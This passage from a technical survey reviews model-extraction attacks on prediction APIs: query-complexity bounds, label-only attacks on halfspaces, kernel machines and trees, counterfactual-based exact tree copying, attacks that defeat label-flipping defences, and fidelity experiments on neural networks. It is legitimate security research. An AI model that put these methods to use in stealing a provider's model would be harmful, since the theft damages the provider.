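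The general theorem covers every victim and every distribution, including a misspecified attacker. For a disagreement coefficient $\theta$, the number of queries is

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\,\theta(\varepsilon/p)}{p^2}\,\log^2\frac{d}{p\,\varepsilon\,\delta}\right).$$

For thresholds, $\theta$ is at most 2 under any distribution, so the dependence on $\varepsilon$ falls from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. On an unfavourable distribution, $\theta(\varepsilon/p)$ can be as large as $p/\varepsilon$. The bound then grows as $1/\varepsilon$ up to logarithmic factors, which is better than $1/\varepsilon^2$ but not an exponential saving.

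The factor $1/p^2$ makes this bound large when the penalty for abstaining is almost as high as the penalty for guessing. For halfspaces with $d = 64$ and $\theta = 8$, the bound with $p = 0.01$ is about 5 million queries before the logarithmic factor, while the ordinary leading term at $\nu = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is 160,000. If the penalty for abstaining is only 0.25, that bound falls to about 8,200.

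How much an abstention hurts the attacker depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who uses the surrogate to avoid fees can forward the inputs on which it abstains to the victim. If the surrogate abstains on 12% of inputs, the attacker still saves 88% of the fees and gets the victim's own labels on the forwarded inputs. An attacker who wants a copy that works without the victim has to replace each abstention with a guess. Random guessing adds $p$ times the share of abstentions to the disagreement rate, which is 0.12 percentage points for $p = 0.01$ and 12% abstentions. Abstention therefore does not get around the lower bound for this attacker, and the savings end when $\varepsilon$ falls to about that size.

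The bound also depends on which classifier the surrogate is compared with. Zhu and Nowak (2022) point out in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* that the $1/\varepsilon^2$ bound returns if the surrogate has to compete with the best classifier that may itself abstain. The learner then has to decide whether abstaining is right. If one label is wrong with a probability very close to $1/2 - p$, this again requires estimating a coin's bias to within about $\varepsilon$.

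Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm has the same computational problem as A², because it needs a version space and searches for the classifier with the fewest errors. Zhu and Nowak replace these searches with least-squares regression. Their learner keeps all regression functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one. For each new input, it computes the lowest and highest probability of label 1 among these functions. If this range lies within $p$ of 1/2, the learner abstains. If the range lies on one side of 1/2, it records the corresponding label. Otherwise, it queries. The number of labels again grows as $1/p^2$ times a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For linear regression functions, the relevant disagreement coefficient is at most of order $d$ under every distribution.

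This efficient method is less useful to an attacker than it looks because its main theorem assumes that one of the regression functions equals the true probability of label 1 at every input. For a victim with fixed labels, this probability is always 0 or 1, so the class of regression functions must contain the victim. Even a linear victim violates the assumption if the regression functions are linear, because a linear function cannot jump from 0 to 1. Zhu and Nowak also give an extension to misspecified regression functions, and *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) develops a regression-based method that works under strictly weaker conditions than realizability.

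The results for neural networks have a similar problem. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (2022) obtains a label complexity polylogarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$ with abstention, but for settings where the probability of label 1 varies smoothly with the input. For a label-only victim, that probability changes abruptly at the decision boundary. Of these abstention results, only Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's clearly covers an arbitrary victim with fixed labels, and their algorithm is the least practical.

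### Finite diameter

The coin-toss victim requires many inputs on which two surrogates disagree, and a finite diameter limits the number of such inputs. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that, without abstention, a misspecified learner can achieve exponential savings under every distribution if and only if both the diameter and the star number are finite. They assume that no label is too close to a fair coin toss, which is always true of a consistent victim.

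Neither a finite star number nor a finite diameter is enough alone. Thresholds on the real line have a star number of 2 but an infinite diameter, because two different thresholds disagree on infinitely many inputs, and a victim can label those inputs by coin toss. Classifiers that each flag a single real number have a diameter of 2 but an infinite star number, so finding the flagged input can take about $1/\varepsilon$ queries.

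The two conditions together are so restrictive that the members of the class can disagree on only finitely many inputs in total. Suppose there were infinitely many disputed inputs. Each classifier differs from a fixed one, $h_0$, on a bounded number of them, so one could pick infinitely many classifiers that each differ from $h_0$ on an input where the others agree with $h_0$. These inputs would make the star number infinite.

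An attacker whose class meets both conditions could therefore query every disputed input, if there are few enough. A service that takes ten yes-or-no answers has only 1,024 possible inputs, so an attacker can copy the whole table of outputs, whatever model produced it. With 64 eight-bit features, the number of inputs is still finite, but at about $10^{154}$ it is too large to query them all. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy remark that both quantities are infinite in many natural settings.

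### Answering from an unexpected class

In the extraction experiment of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the attacker knows which class contains the victim. A provider could try to break this assumption by training an unusual kind of model and not disclosing the kind.

Using a model class the attacker does not expect has an advantage over altering the answers, because every customer still gets the victim's actual label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues apply the $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ bound to providers who sometimes return a different label, which makes $\nu$ positive by giving customers wrong answers. With an unexpected class, $\nu$ is positive for the attacker without any altered labels. The attacker cannot safely use binary search or CAL, and no number of queries raises its fidelity above $1 - \nu$.

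However, the attacker can detect the mismatch. If its surrogate should be almost perfect but disagrees with the victim on 5% of inputs, 100 random queries will reveal at least one disagreement with a probability of more than 99%. The attacker can then try a larger class. In the example with quadratic classifiers, reaching 98% fidelity takes about 217,000 queries. If the victim were a halfspace and the attacker knew it, about 3,200 random queries would be enough. The defence multiplies the number of queries by almost 70, but at the \$0.0001 per prediction that Chandrasekaran and colleagues list for Amazon, all 217,000 queries cost about \$22.

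The provider can take little assurance from the lower bound unless it can show that its model's labels look patternless on the disputed inputs. It could make them look that way by using a cryptographic function with a secret key to assign fixed labels in some region. No efficient attacker could then predict those labels, but their accuracy for customers would be close to chance. A model that is useful in the disputed region has to be right on most of it, so its labels follow whatever pattern the true labels have, and an attacker using a suitable hypothesis class can learn that pattern.

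The provider also doesn't control $\nu$, which depends on the class the attacker picks, but it can estimate its exposure by labelling a large sample with its own model and training common types of classifier on those labels. Each trained copy's disagreement rate on fresh inputs is an estimated upper limit on $\nu$ for that class. If a copy from a standard class agrees with the provider's model on 99% of inputs, using an unusual model offers little protection against attackers who need no more agreement than that. Poor results from every class would be more encouraging, but an attacker might still succeed with a class the provider did not try.

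## Experiments on linear models, kernel machines and trees

Most of the query counts so far come from bounds with all constants set to one, so a real attack could need many more queries or far fewer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran active learning algorithms against models they had trained on public datasets. The attacker received only labels and knew what kind of model the victim was. They priced each query at \$0.0001, Amazon's rate.

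### Halfspaces

The linear victims were halfspaces through the origin, and the attacker synthesized all its queries with an algorithm published by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang in 2015. The algorithm keeps an approximation of the version space and in each round constructs an input whose label will shrink that space quickly. The attack ended when the geometric error $\|w^* - w\|$, the distance between the unit vectors of victim and surrogate, fell below a target.

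For a victim trained on images of handwritten digits with 64 features, the attack took 700 queries to reach an error of 0.001 and 900 queries, or \$0.09, to reach 0.0001. The rate $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ gives about 640 and 850. Reducing the error tenfold took 200 more queries, close to the increase of $d \log_2 10 \approx 213$ that the rate gives. If the number of queries had grown with $1/\varepsilon$, as for passive learning, it would have risen from 700 to 7,000.

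A counting argument shows that no label-only attack could use far fewer than the 900 queries measured. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, an attacker can output at most $2^q$ different surrogates, each within 0.0001 of only a tiny share of the possible victims. Covering all directions in 64 dimensions to that accuracy takes at least $2^{841}$ surrogates, so an attack that works against every victim needs at least 841 queries. The measured count is 7% above this bound.

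Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that geometric error often has no direct correlation with fidelity. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, an error of 0.0001 corresponds to a fidelity of 99.997%. For other input distributions, we know only that the surrogate agrees with the target model on any input whose distance from the boundary is at least a ten-thousandth of its length. Few real images are likely to be closer than that, so fidelity was probably very high, but the experiment did not measure it.

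The researchers also used the victim's vector $w^*$ to decide when to stop, which a real attacker couldn't do. Alternatively, they stopped when the surrogate had barely changed for 20 rounds. On the digits this happened after 503 queries, at an error of 0.0073. An attacker can therefore stop at a reasonable point without knowing $w^*$, but won't know how large the remaining error is.

The baseline was an older algorithm by Lowd and Meek that security researchers had used widely. On the digits, it took 1,879 queries and ended with an error of 0.665. That error corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between surrogate and victim, or about 22% disagreement on evenly spread inputs. Lowd and Meek did not design their method to minimize geometric error, and it needs more queries when some feature has a very small weight.

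On three datasets, a statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the synthesized queries came from the same distribution as the training inputs. A provider could refuse such queries, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that genuine customers may send outliers too.

### Kernel machines

A kernel support vector machine computes a score for each input $x$,

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i) + b,$$

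and returns its sign as the label. The $x_i$ are training inputs, and the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. With the common radial basis function kernel, this is a linear classifier on infinitely many features, so the rate $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gives no finite number of queries.

Tramèr and colleagues had attacked these models by adaptive retraining. Their attacker runs binary searches on the victim, using one query per step, to find inputs near its boundary, then adds these to the training set and retrains the surrogate. In the attack by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the attacker searches its own surrogate instead. It generates many random inputs, queries the victim only on the one whose score under the surrogate is closest to zero, and retrains after each answer. Like the margin-based methods for halfspaces, this concentrates queries near the surrogate's boundary, but it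 has no guarantee.

| Dataset | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | Searching on the surrogate: queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast Cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

They summarize this as 5 to 224 times fewer queries. But on three of the four datasets, the surrogate trained with fewer queries also makes 3.5 to 5 times as many errors. If the error of adaptive retraining is inversely proportional to the number of queries, adaptive retraining would have reached these lower accuracies with about 3,100, 210 and 260 queries on Mushroom, Breast Cancer and Diabetes. The reduction in queries would then shrink from factors of 11, 9 and 5 to about 3, 2 and 1.6.

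Adult is the exception, with better accuracy from 48 queries than from 10,901. Tramèr and colleagues used a version of this dataset with 108 features, and 48 labels are surprisingly few for a model of that size. The victim may have given nearly all test inputs the same label, in which case a surrogate that always returned this label would also have scored well. I would not treat the factor of 224 as typical.

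### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests on single features, such as "age above 40", and assigns a label to each final group, called a leaf. Tramèr and colleagues introduced an attack on trees called path finding, which requires answers that identify the leaf an input falls into. The attacker starts with a random input and varies one feature at a time, using binary search for numerical features, to find the values at which the leaf changes. This gives the complete set of conditions for the starting leaf. Each change also leads to a new leaf, and the attacker continues until it has explored them all.

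Prediction services did not return leaf identifiers as such, but their confidence values often differed from leaf to leaf and served the same purpose. Some services also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the value of the node where the missing feature was needed, which can reveal the tree from the top down. On the BigML service, path finding copied one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013. Both copies agreed with the victim on every tested input. (The researchers had trained the victims themselves, in their own accounts on the service.)

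An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell when an input moves into a neighbouring leaf with the same label. Queries can then miss a small leaf with a different label, just as they can miss a short interval on a line. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore tried importance weighted active learning (IWAL), which queries inputs at random with varying probabilities and weights the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. They drew the inputs uniformly instead of from real data.

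| Dataset | Path finding: queries | IWAL: queries | Victim's accuracy | IWAL surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| GSS happiness survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Steak survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |

On the two largest datasets, IWAL needed about 13 times as many queries as path finding, and its queries cost roughly \$25 per dataset. It needed 1.5 times as many queries as path finding on Iris, but only about a quarter as many on the steak survey.

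The comparison is less favourable to IWAL than it looks, because path finding reconstructs the victim and IWAL may not. The steak surrogate is 21 percentage points more accurate than the victim. If both figures come from the same test inputs, the two must disagree on at least 21% of them, so fidelity is at most 79% and the surrogate isn't a close copy, though it may be a better classifier. On Adult, the accuracies are compatible with any fidelity from 61% to 99%.

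These results are also weak evidence about IWAL's theory. Its guarantee requires searching the whole class for the best tree that labels an input differently from the current tree, but the experiment only changed the current tree's label for that input. The experiment also didn't compare IWAL with random queries, so we don't know whether choosing the queries helped.

### Confidence values

The limit of about 841 queries for a 64-dimensional halfspace holds because each label carries at most one bit. The 900 labels amount to about 14 bits for each of the victim's 64 weights, roughly enough to specify a number to a precision of 0.0001. A precise confidence value carries many more bits than a label, so an attacker who sees these values can recover a logistic regression with 64 features and an offset from 65 queries by solving 65 linear equations.

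Tramèr and colleagues used this method, called equation solving, on logistic regressions trained on several two-class datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The surrogates agreed with the victims on every tested input, whether from the test data or drawn uniformly, and their confidence values differed by less than $10^{-9}$.

A model with more than two classes returns one confidence value per class, so each query supplies several equations, though these are no longer linear. Extracting a ten-class digit classifier with 650 parameters from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was copied with 99.96% fidelity on test data using 11,125 queries. For such a network, the solver can converge to a solution that doesn't match the victim exactly, and additional equations help avoid this.

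Solving the equations for a kernel version of logistic regression can also expose private data, because the model's formula contains training inputs, which are among the unknowns. From a model built on 20 images of digits, the researchers recovered recognizable versions of some of the images.

Some interfaces return explanations, which can reveal even more. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) is a systematic review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It gives the example of a service that returns the gradient, which is how fast the model's score changes with each feature. For a linear model, one such answer contains all the weights. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday criticize the common practice of calling both this service and one that returns only labels "black-box", because an attacker learns far more from the gradient.

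### Counterfactuals and exact copies of trees

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, show how an attacker can copy a tree exactly if the interface returns counterfactual explanations, the nearest inputs with another label. Their attacker can ask for the nearest counterfactual within a given region, or learn that the region contains none. It starts with the whole input space as one box and repeats the following steps until no boxes are left:

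1. Query the centre of a box and ask for the nearest counterfactual inside the box.
2. If there is one, cut the box in two at each feature value where the counterfactual differs from the centre, and put the new boxes on the list.
3. If there is none, give the whole box the centre's label.

For example, if the centre is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the counterfactual is $(0.5, 0.4)$, the tree must have a split at 0.4 on the second feature.

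Step 3 explains why label-only bounds do not apply to this interface. With labels alone, ruling out a hidden exception of probability $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random queries, whereas one counterfactual answer rules out every exception in the box. For the interval detector that flags one input in 1,000, a label-only attacker without a flagged example needed about 1,028 queries to reach a disagreement rate of 0.0001. An attacker with counterfactuals can make a perfect copy with five queries, using two to find the endpoints and three to confirm the pieces in between.

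Khouna and colleagues compare their attacker with one who already knows the tree and only needs to prove that it is correct. For a tree with $n$ distinct splits, this second attacker needs at least $2n+1$ queries, one for each split and one for each leaf. If $s_i$ is the number of splits on feature $i$, the worst-case ratio between the two attackers simplifies to

$$\frac{2\prod_i (s_i + 1) - 1}{2n+1}.$$

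With one feature the ratio is 1, so the attack is optimal. With ten features and two splits on each, it is about 2,900. There is also a proof that no other method that keeps dividing the space in this way has a better worst-case ratio. The attack is therefore guaranteed to copy the tree exactly, but the guarantee on the number of queries is quite weak when the tree uses many features.

In the experiments, the attack usually needed far fewer queries than path finding, often by orders of magnitude, although the gap narrowed for large trees on the datasets with the most features. The attack also works on random forests, which take a vote among many trees. Forests of 5 to 100 trees trained on the COMPAS criminal justice dataset averaged roughly 490 to 9,150 nodes, and the attack copied them perfectly with 74 to 148 queries.

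COMPAS is an easy case because it has only five features, three of them binary, so even a large forest computes a fairly simple function. The attack also needs the exact nearest counterfactual and the option to restrict the search to a region. Many services would not offer this, and a provider can remove the guarantee by returning approximate counterfactuals, which are nearly as useful as explanations.

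### Answers flipped at random

A provider that returns only labels can make theft harder by flipping each answer independently with probability $\rho < 1/2$. An attacker can send each query $r$ times and take the majority label. Proposition 1 of Chandrasekaran and colleagues bounds how many repetitions this takes.

On average a share $\rho$ of the $r$ answers is wrong, and the majority is wrong only if this share reaches one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, this has probability at most

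$$e^{-2r(1/2 - \rho)^2} = e^{-r(1-2\rho)^2/2}.$$

If the original attack makes $q$ queries, the chance that any of the $q$ majorities is wrong is at most $q$ times as large. It falls to $\delta$ when

$$r = \frac{2}{(1-2\rho)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}.$$

The attack then makes $rq$ queries in total and fails with probability at most $2\delta$, including the original attack's chance of failure. (Proposition 1 has an 8 in place of the 2 because its proof uses a looser inequality.) Since $r$ grows only logarithmically with $q$, an attack with exponential savings in queries keeps them.

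The proof uses $\rho$ only as an upper limit on the flip probability, so it also covers bounded noise, where that probability varies by input but never exceeds some $\rho$ below one half.

For $\rho = 0.4$, the factor $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ is 25. With $q = 900$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the attacker would repeat each query 490 times and make about 441,000 queries, which would cost \$44. The experiment used a better method by Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, which breaks the 64-dimensional problem into 63 smaller ones and tolerates wrong answers without a separate vote on every query. It reached a geometric error of 0.0001 with 36,546 queries, which cost \$3.65. The attacker has to know $\rho$ beforehand.

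This is again close to the best possible. An answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits of information, so the 841 bits needed for a surrogate this precise take at least about 29,000 answers. Flipping labels is a bad trade for the provider, because it raised the price of theft only from 9 cents to under \$4, while every customer would have received a wrong label 40% of the time.

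Majority voting fails if the provider always gives the same wrong answer to the same query, for example by using a secret key to decide which inputs' labels to flip. The attacker then needs different inputs that have the same true label. For a halfspace through the origin, these are easy to find because $x$, $2x$ and $3x$ all lie on the same side of the boundary. If the provider rescales inputs before deciding whether to flip their labels, the attacker can send slightly different inputs, which works except very close to the boundary.

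### Noise near the boundary

In 2014, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a more careful defence, which flips labels mainly on the inputs that active learners query. The provider trains a distribution of accurate halfspaces and draws a new one to answer each query. These halfspaces agree on most inputs but disagree near the boundary.

In the simplest case, the provider draws the vector from a normal distribution around a mean $\mu$ of length one, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. For an input of length one at distance $t$ from the mean boundary, the answer is wrong with probability

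$$\rho(t) = \Pr[\xi > t/\sigma],$$

where $\xi$ is a standard normal variable. This is 16% at $t = \sigma$, 46% at $t = \sigma/10$ and 49.6% at $t = \sigma/100$. The repetition factor $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ at the last two distances is about 160 and 16,000. An active learner's queries get closer to the boundary as its surrogate improves, so each one takes more and more repetitions, and Proposition 1 gives no common limit because $\rho(t)$ can be arbitrarily close to one half.

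In tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, both of their algorithms placed most queries very close to the boundary. They drew 1,000 halfspaces from the provider's distribution to label the queries constructed by the method of Chen, Hassani and Karbasi. On average, about half of the halfspaces gave the wrong label, and sometimes slightly more than half did. When more than half are wrong, a majority vote makes the wrong label more likely. The method did not recover the victim model, with or without voting.

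A much simpler attack did. The attacker draws $m$ inputs $x_i$ uniformly from the unit sphere, collects the answers $y_i = \pm 1$, and computes

$$v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i.$$

The surrogate's vector is $v$ scaled to length one. The terms cancel out on average in every direction perpendicular to $\mu$, by symmetry, but add up along $\mu$ because each answer is more often right than wrong. Most random inputs are far enough from the boundary that, in 64 dimensions with $\sigma = 1/8$, only about a quarter of the answers are wrong. The attack is passive in that no query depends on earlier answers, so the attacker can send all the queries at once.

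The attack took at most 10,000 queries (\$1) to reach a geometric error of about 0.1, and about 10 million (\$1,000) to reach 0.001. The proven bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, with a large constant that was unnecessary in the experiments. On evenly spread inputs, an error of 0.1 means about 97% fidelity. The defence therefore does little against someone who wants a decent copy, but a nearly perfect copy takes thousands of times as many queries as the 700 that were enough on the digits without the defence.

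Better queries would not restore the exponential savings. Tilting the mean boundary by a small angle $\varepsilon$ changes the probability of either answer by at most about $0.4\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, whichever input the attacker sends. Detecting a change this small takes on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ answers, just as detecting a slight bias in a coin takes many flips. For $\sigma = 1/8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 16,000 answers, even if the attacker knows which direction the boundary might tilt.

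### Predictions left untested

The halfspace experiments confirm that the number of synthesized queries grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the attacker knows the victim's model class, even if labels are flipped independently. There is no such formula to confirm for kernel machines and trees, but the experiments show that label-only attacks on these models can work with anywhere from dozens to hundreds of thousands of queries.

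None of these studies measured the disagreement coefficient $\theta$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote a bound that contains it, but $\theta$ matters for attackers who query a pool of natural inputs, and their attackers constructed inputs or drew them uniformly. A direct test would be to run CAL on pools from several distributions with known $\theta$ and check whether the query counts rise with $\theta$.

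These experiments also don't test the effect of the best-in-class disagreement $\nu$, because the attacker always used the same type of model as the victim. They therefore provide no support for the $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ term. Tramèr and colleagues left other choices of model type as an open problem, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues said it was unclear how synthesized queries would perform if an attacker tried, for example, to fit a halfspace to a decision tree.

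## Experiments on neural networks

For neural networks, the bounds on label complexity are far higher than the number of queries attackers need. A neural network passes its input through layers of connected units, and training adjusts the weights of the connections. Even a small image classifier has millions of weights, and its VC dimension $d$ is at least of the same order. For deep networks with ReLU units, $d$ is closer to the number of weights times the number of layers.

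### The bounds compared with real attacks

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained three victims on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and attacked each one with 180 surrogates. The victims returned only labels. The smallest victim, a network called SimpleNet, has about 5 million weights. A surrogate with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and units) reached 90.61% fidelity after 45,000 queries. With constants set to one and $d$ equal to the number of weights, the passive bound for this disagreement rate is

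$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} = \frac{5{,}000{,}000}{0.0939} \approx 53 \text{ million}$$

labels, about 1,200 times as many as the attacker used. The CAL rate does not help. Even if $\theta$ has its smallest possible value of 1, $\theta\, d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 17 million. (These formulas are for two classes, and allowing for ten would not make them smaller.)

The gap widens for larger networks. Another victim, ResNet-34, has 21 million weights. An attacker copied one version of it with 82% fidelity using 1,000 queries, while the passive bound for that fidelity is about 115 million.

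These results are consistent with the theory, which has to cover the hardest victims and distributions. Networks trained on photographs are evidently much easier to copy, but a provider can't use the theory to work out how much easier.

Nobody knows $\theta$ for such a network, and it may be close to its maximum of $1/\varepsilon$. If the architecture has a few spare units, they can flip the label in a tiny region around any chosen input and leave the victim's other labels almost unchanged. Every input then lies in the region of disagreement, just as every point on a line lies in some very short interval.

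CAL fails for the same reason. It can infer an input's label only if no network that fits the labels so far would give that input a different label. Training can find such a network but cannot prove that none exists. With 45,000 labels and 5 million weights, one almost certainly exists, so CAL would query every input it draws.

Hardness results are just as uninformative about trained networks. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that copying a network with random weights takes a number of samples exponential in its depth, if the attacker's learning method uses only noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent and many other common methods do. But the networks that providers sell are trained, so their weights aren't random. Jagielski and colleagues also show that testing whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard in general, even given the weights of both.

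Some theorems apply to neural networks, but they don't predict how many queries a particular trained network takes. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, presents active learning algorithms for neural networks with nearly minimax-optimal label complexity, meaning that no algorithm does much better on the hardest problem in the family considered. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, state a query bound alongside their attack on image classifiers. It is the repetition bound for randomly flipped labels, which is calculated from the number of queries needed without flipping, and that number is unknown for networks.

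### When only the last layer is unknown

The bounds become more useful if the provider has built on a public model. Many providers download a network pretrained on a large general dataset and train only a new final layer, which is a linear classifier on the features that the rest of the network computes. An attacker who downloads the same network only has to copy the final layer, and $\nu$ is zero.

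Raj and Varma (2025) tested this case in *Examining the Threat Landscape* with ViT-L/16, a pretrained image network with 303 million weights. It computes 1,024 features, so a final layer for ten classes has only 10,250 weights. Their attacker sent 5,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of over a million images, and received only a label for each. The surrogate agreed with the victim on 94.68% of CIFAR-10 test images.

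Training only the last layer of a public network leaves the attacker with thousands of unknown parameters instead of hundreds of millions. With $d$ = 303 million, the passive bound for this fidelity is 5.7 billion labels. With $d$ = 10,250, it is about 190,000, and the rate $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 43,000. The last two figures are still 39 and 9 times the number of queries used, but a provider could use them as a rough guide.

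The same attack did much worse on Indoor-67, a set of photographs of 67 kinds of room, where the surrogate agreed with the victim on only 58.51% of test images. Since $\nu$ is zero, the choice of hypothesis class can't explain the disagreement on the other 41%. The final layer has almost 69,000 weights, the attacker had about 75 labels per kind of room, and most ImageNet photographs don't show rooms. Low fidelity is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has picked the wrong hypothesis class.

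### What limits fidelity?

Jagielski and colleagues argued that attacks that train a surrogate cannot produce a truly faithful copy. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on the same labels produce networks that disagree on some inputs. For high fidelity, they instead used a method that calculates the weights of a two-layer network directly but needs the victim's numerical outputs in double precision.

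Oliynyk and colleagues examined where the disagreements occur. The table shows their results for surrogates that share the victim's architecture, after 45,000 queries. "From scratch" means that the victim's training started from random weights.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where the victim is right | Agreement where the victim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 91.76% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
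| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

The surrogates learned the victims' correct answers well but their mistakes poorly. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the victim's accuracy limits fidelity, so more accurate victims are easier to copy. A surrogate that is always right has a fidelity equal to the victim's accuracy, and a surrogate can exceed that only by copying some of the victim's mistakes.

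However, a surrogate's fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy. In one of their own experiments, a ResNet-34 surrogate reached 91.95% fidelity to SimpleNet, slightly above SimpleNet's accuracy. Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, report larger differences. They attacked a small, a medium and a large victim on each of two image datasets, and in all six cases a single ResNet surrogate's fidelity was higher than the victim's accuracy. The small CIFAR-10 victim was 83.6% accurate, while the single surrogate reached 85.18% fidelity and a combination of six architectures reached 86.96%. They measured accuracy and fidelity on different halves of the test set, but a model's accuracy on two random halves of 5,000 images rarely differs by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

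The source of the queries probably explains much of the difference. In the table above, the attacker sent images from the victim's own training set, while in the experiments by Pape and colleagues the attacker sent images that the victim was not trained on. A network usually labels nearly all of its training images correctly, so its answers give the surrogate few mistakes to learn. This would also explain why the surrogate of the from-scratch ResNet-34 was 96.67% accurate, three points more than its victim.

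Oliynyk and colleagues also ran attacks with CINIC-10, another collection of photographs of the same ten classes. Their figures imply that a ResNet-18 surrogate reproduced 23% of SimpleNet's mistakes after training on CIFAR-10 images and 43% after training on CINIC-10 images. The second surrogate made more mistakes overall, which may explain part of this increase. Still, an attacker who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes should probably avoid the victim's training data, even if it is available.

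Fidelity in these experiments is limited mostly by training rather than by $\nu$. When surrogate and victim share an architecture, $\nu$ is zero because the surrogate could have the victim's exact weights. Even with different architectures, $\nu$ may be tiny. Large networks can typically fit arbitrary labels on tens of thousands of images, so some SimpleNet probably matches a ResNet-34 on all 10,000 test images, but training on the labels of other images doesn't find it.

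More queries would remove some of the disagreement. For the pretrained ResNet-34, it fell from 9.09% at 5,000 queries to 3.16% at 45,000, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. At the passive rate of $1/n$ for the realizable case, it would have fallen to 1%. For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, it fell only from 7.61% at 20,000 queries to 6.50% at 45,000. Here the surrogate started from pretrained weights and the victim did not, so training may lead the surrogate to a different kind of solution however many labels it gets.

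One could define an effective $\nu$ as the lowest disagreement rate that the attacker's training procedure reaches with unlimited labels. The attacker could lower it by changing the starting weights or the training method, without switching to a larger class. No experiment here measures this effective $\nu$, so none tests whether the number of queries grows as $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$.

### Mismatched architectures and pretrained surrogates

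Attackers usually don't know the victim's architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues tried three surrogate architectures on each victim, and the table gives the fidelity for two of the victims after 1,000 and 45,000 queries.

| Surrogate | SimpleNet victim: 1,000 | 45,000 | Pretrained ResNet-34 victim: 1,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 50.39% | 90.61% | 48.16% | 90.33% |
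| ResNet-18, pretrained | 81.31% | 91.71% | 82.68% | 95.44% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 80.01% | 91.95% | 81.79% | 96.84% |

Both mismatched surrogates copied the SimpleNet victim better than another SimpleNet did, so knowing the victim's architecture would not have helped the attacker. ResNet-18 reached higher fidelity with 1,000 queries than the SimpleNet surrogate did with 10,000 (79.93%). Pretraining is the likely reason, although the ResNets are also larger.

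A surrogate with a weaker architecture than the target's copies it less faithfully. After 45,000 queries, SimpleNet's fidelity to the pretrained ResNet-34 was 6.5 points lower than the matching surrogate's. SimpleNet's fidelity rose by almost five points between 20,000 and 45,000 queries, so it is unclear whether it has a lower maximum fidelity or only needs more queries.

The experiments of Raj and Varma separate the two effects slightly better. When the victim was a small pretrained network, ViT-S/16, with a new final layer, a surrogate built on the same network beat one built on the much larger ViT-L/16 by 2 to 9 points on all three datasets. The matching surrogate can represent the victim exactly, which the larger network's features may not allow. But good features can matter more than an exact match. When the victim used the weaker features of ResNet-18, the ViT-L/16 surrogate agreed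 with it on 46.23% of images from Caltech-256, a set of 256 object categories, while a matching surrogate agreed on 25.27%.

Using a surrogate with an architecture similar to the victim's helped only a little in the attacks by Pape and colleagues. A ResNet surrogate was about 1.3 points better than an Inception surrogate when the large victim was also a ResNet. For the small and medium victims, the two surrogates were within half a point of each other.

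A mismatch in pretraining can matter more than a mismatch in architecture. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained SimpleNet surrogates on 45,000 computer-generated images, fidelity was 68% for both victims trained from scratch and 51% for the pretrained one. With real CIFAR-10 images, the gap was at most about one percentage point.

Raj and Varma warn that large pretrained networks, known as foundation models, make victim models easier to steal. On CIFAR-10, their ViT-L/16 attacker agreed with a ViT-L/16 victim on 94.28% of images and with a ResNet-18 victim on only 73.20%. However, the ViT-L/16 victim was 97.61% accurate and the ResNet-18 victim only 80.74%, because the ResNet-18 victim's provider had trained just the final layer on rather weak features.

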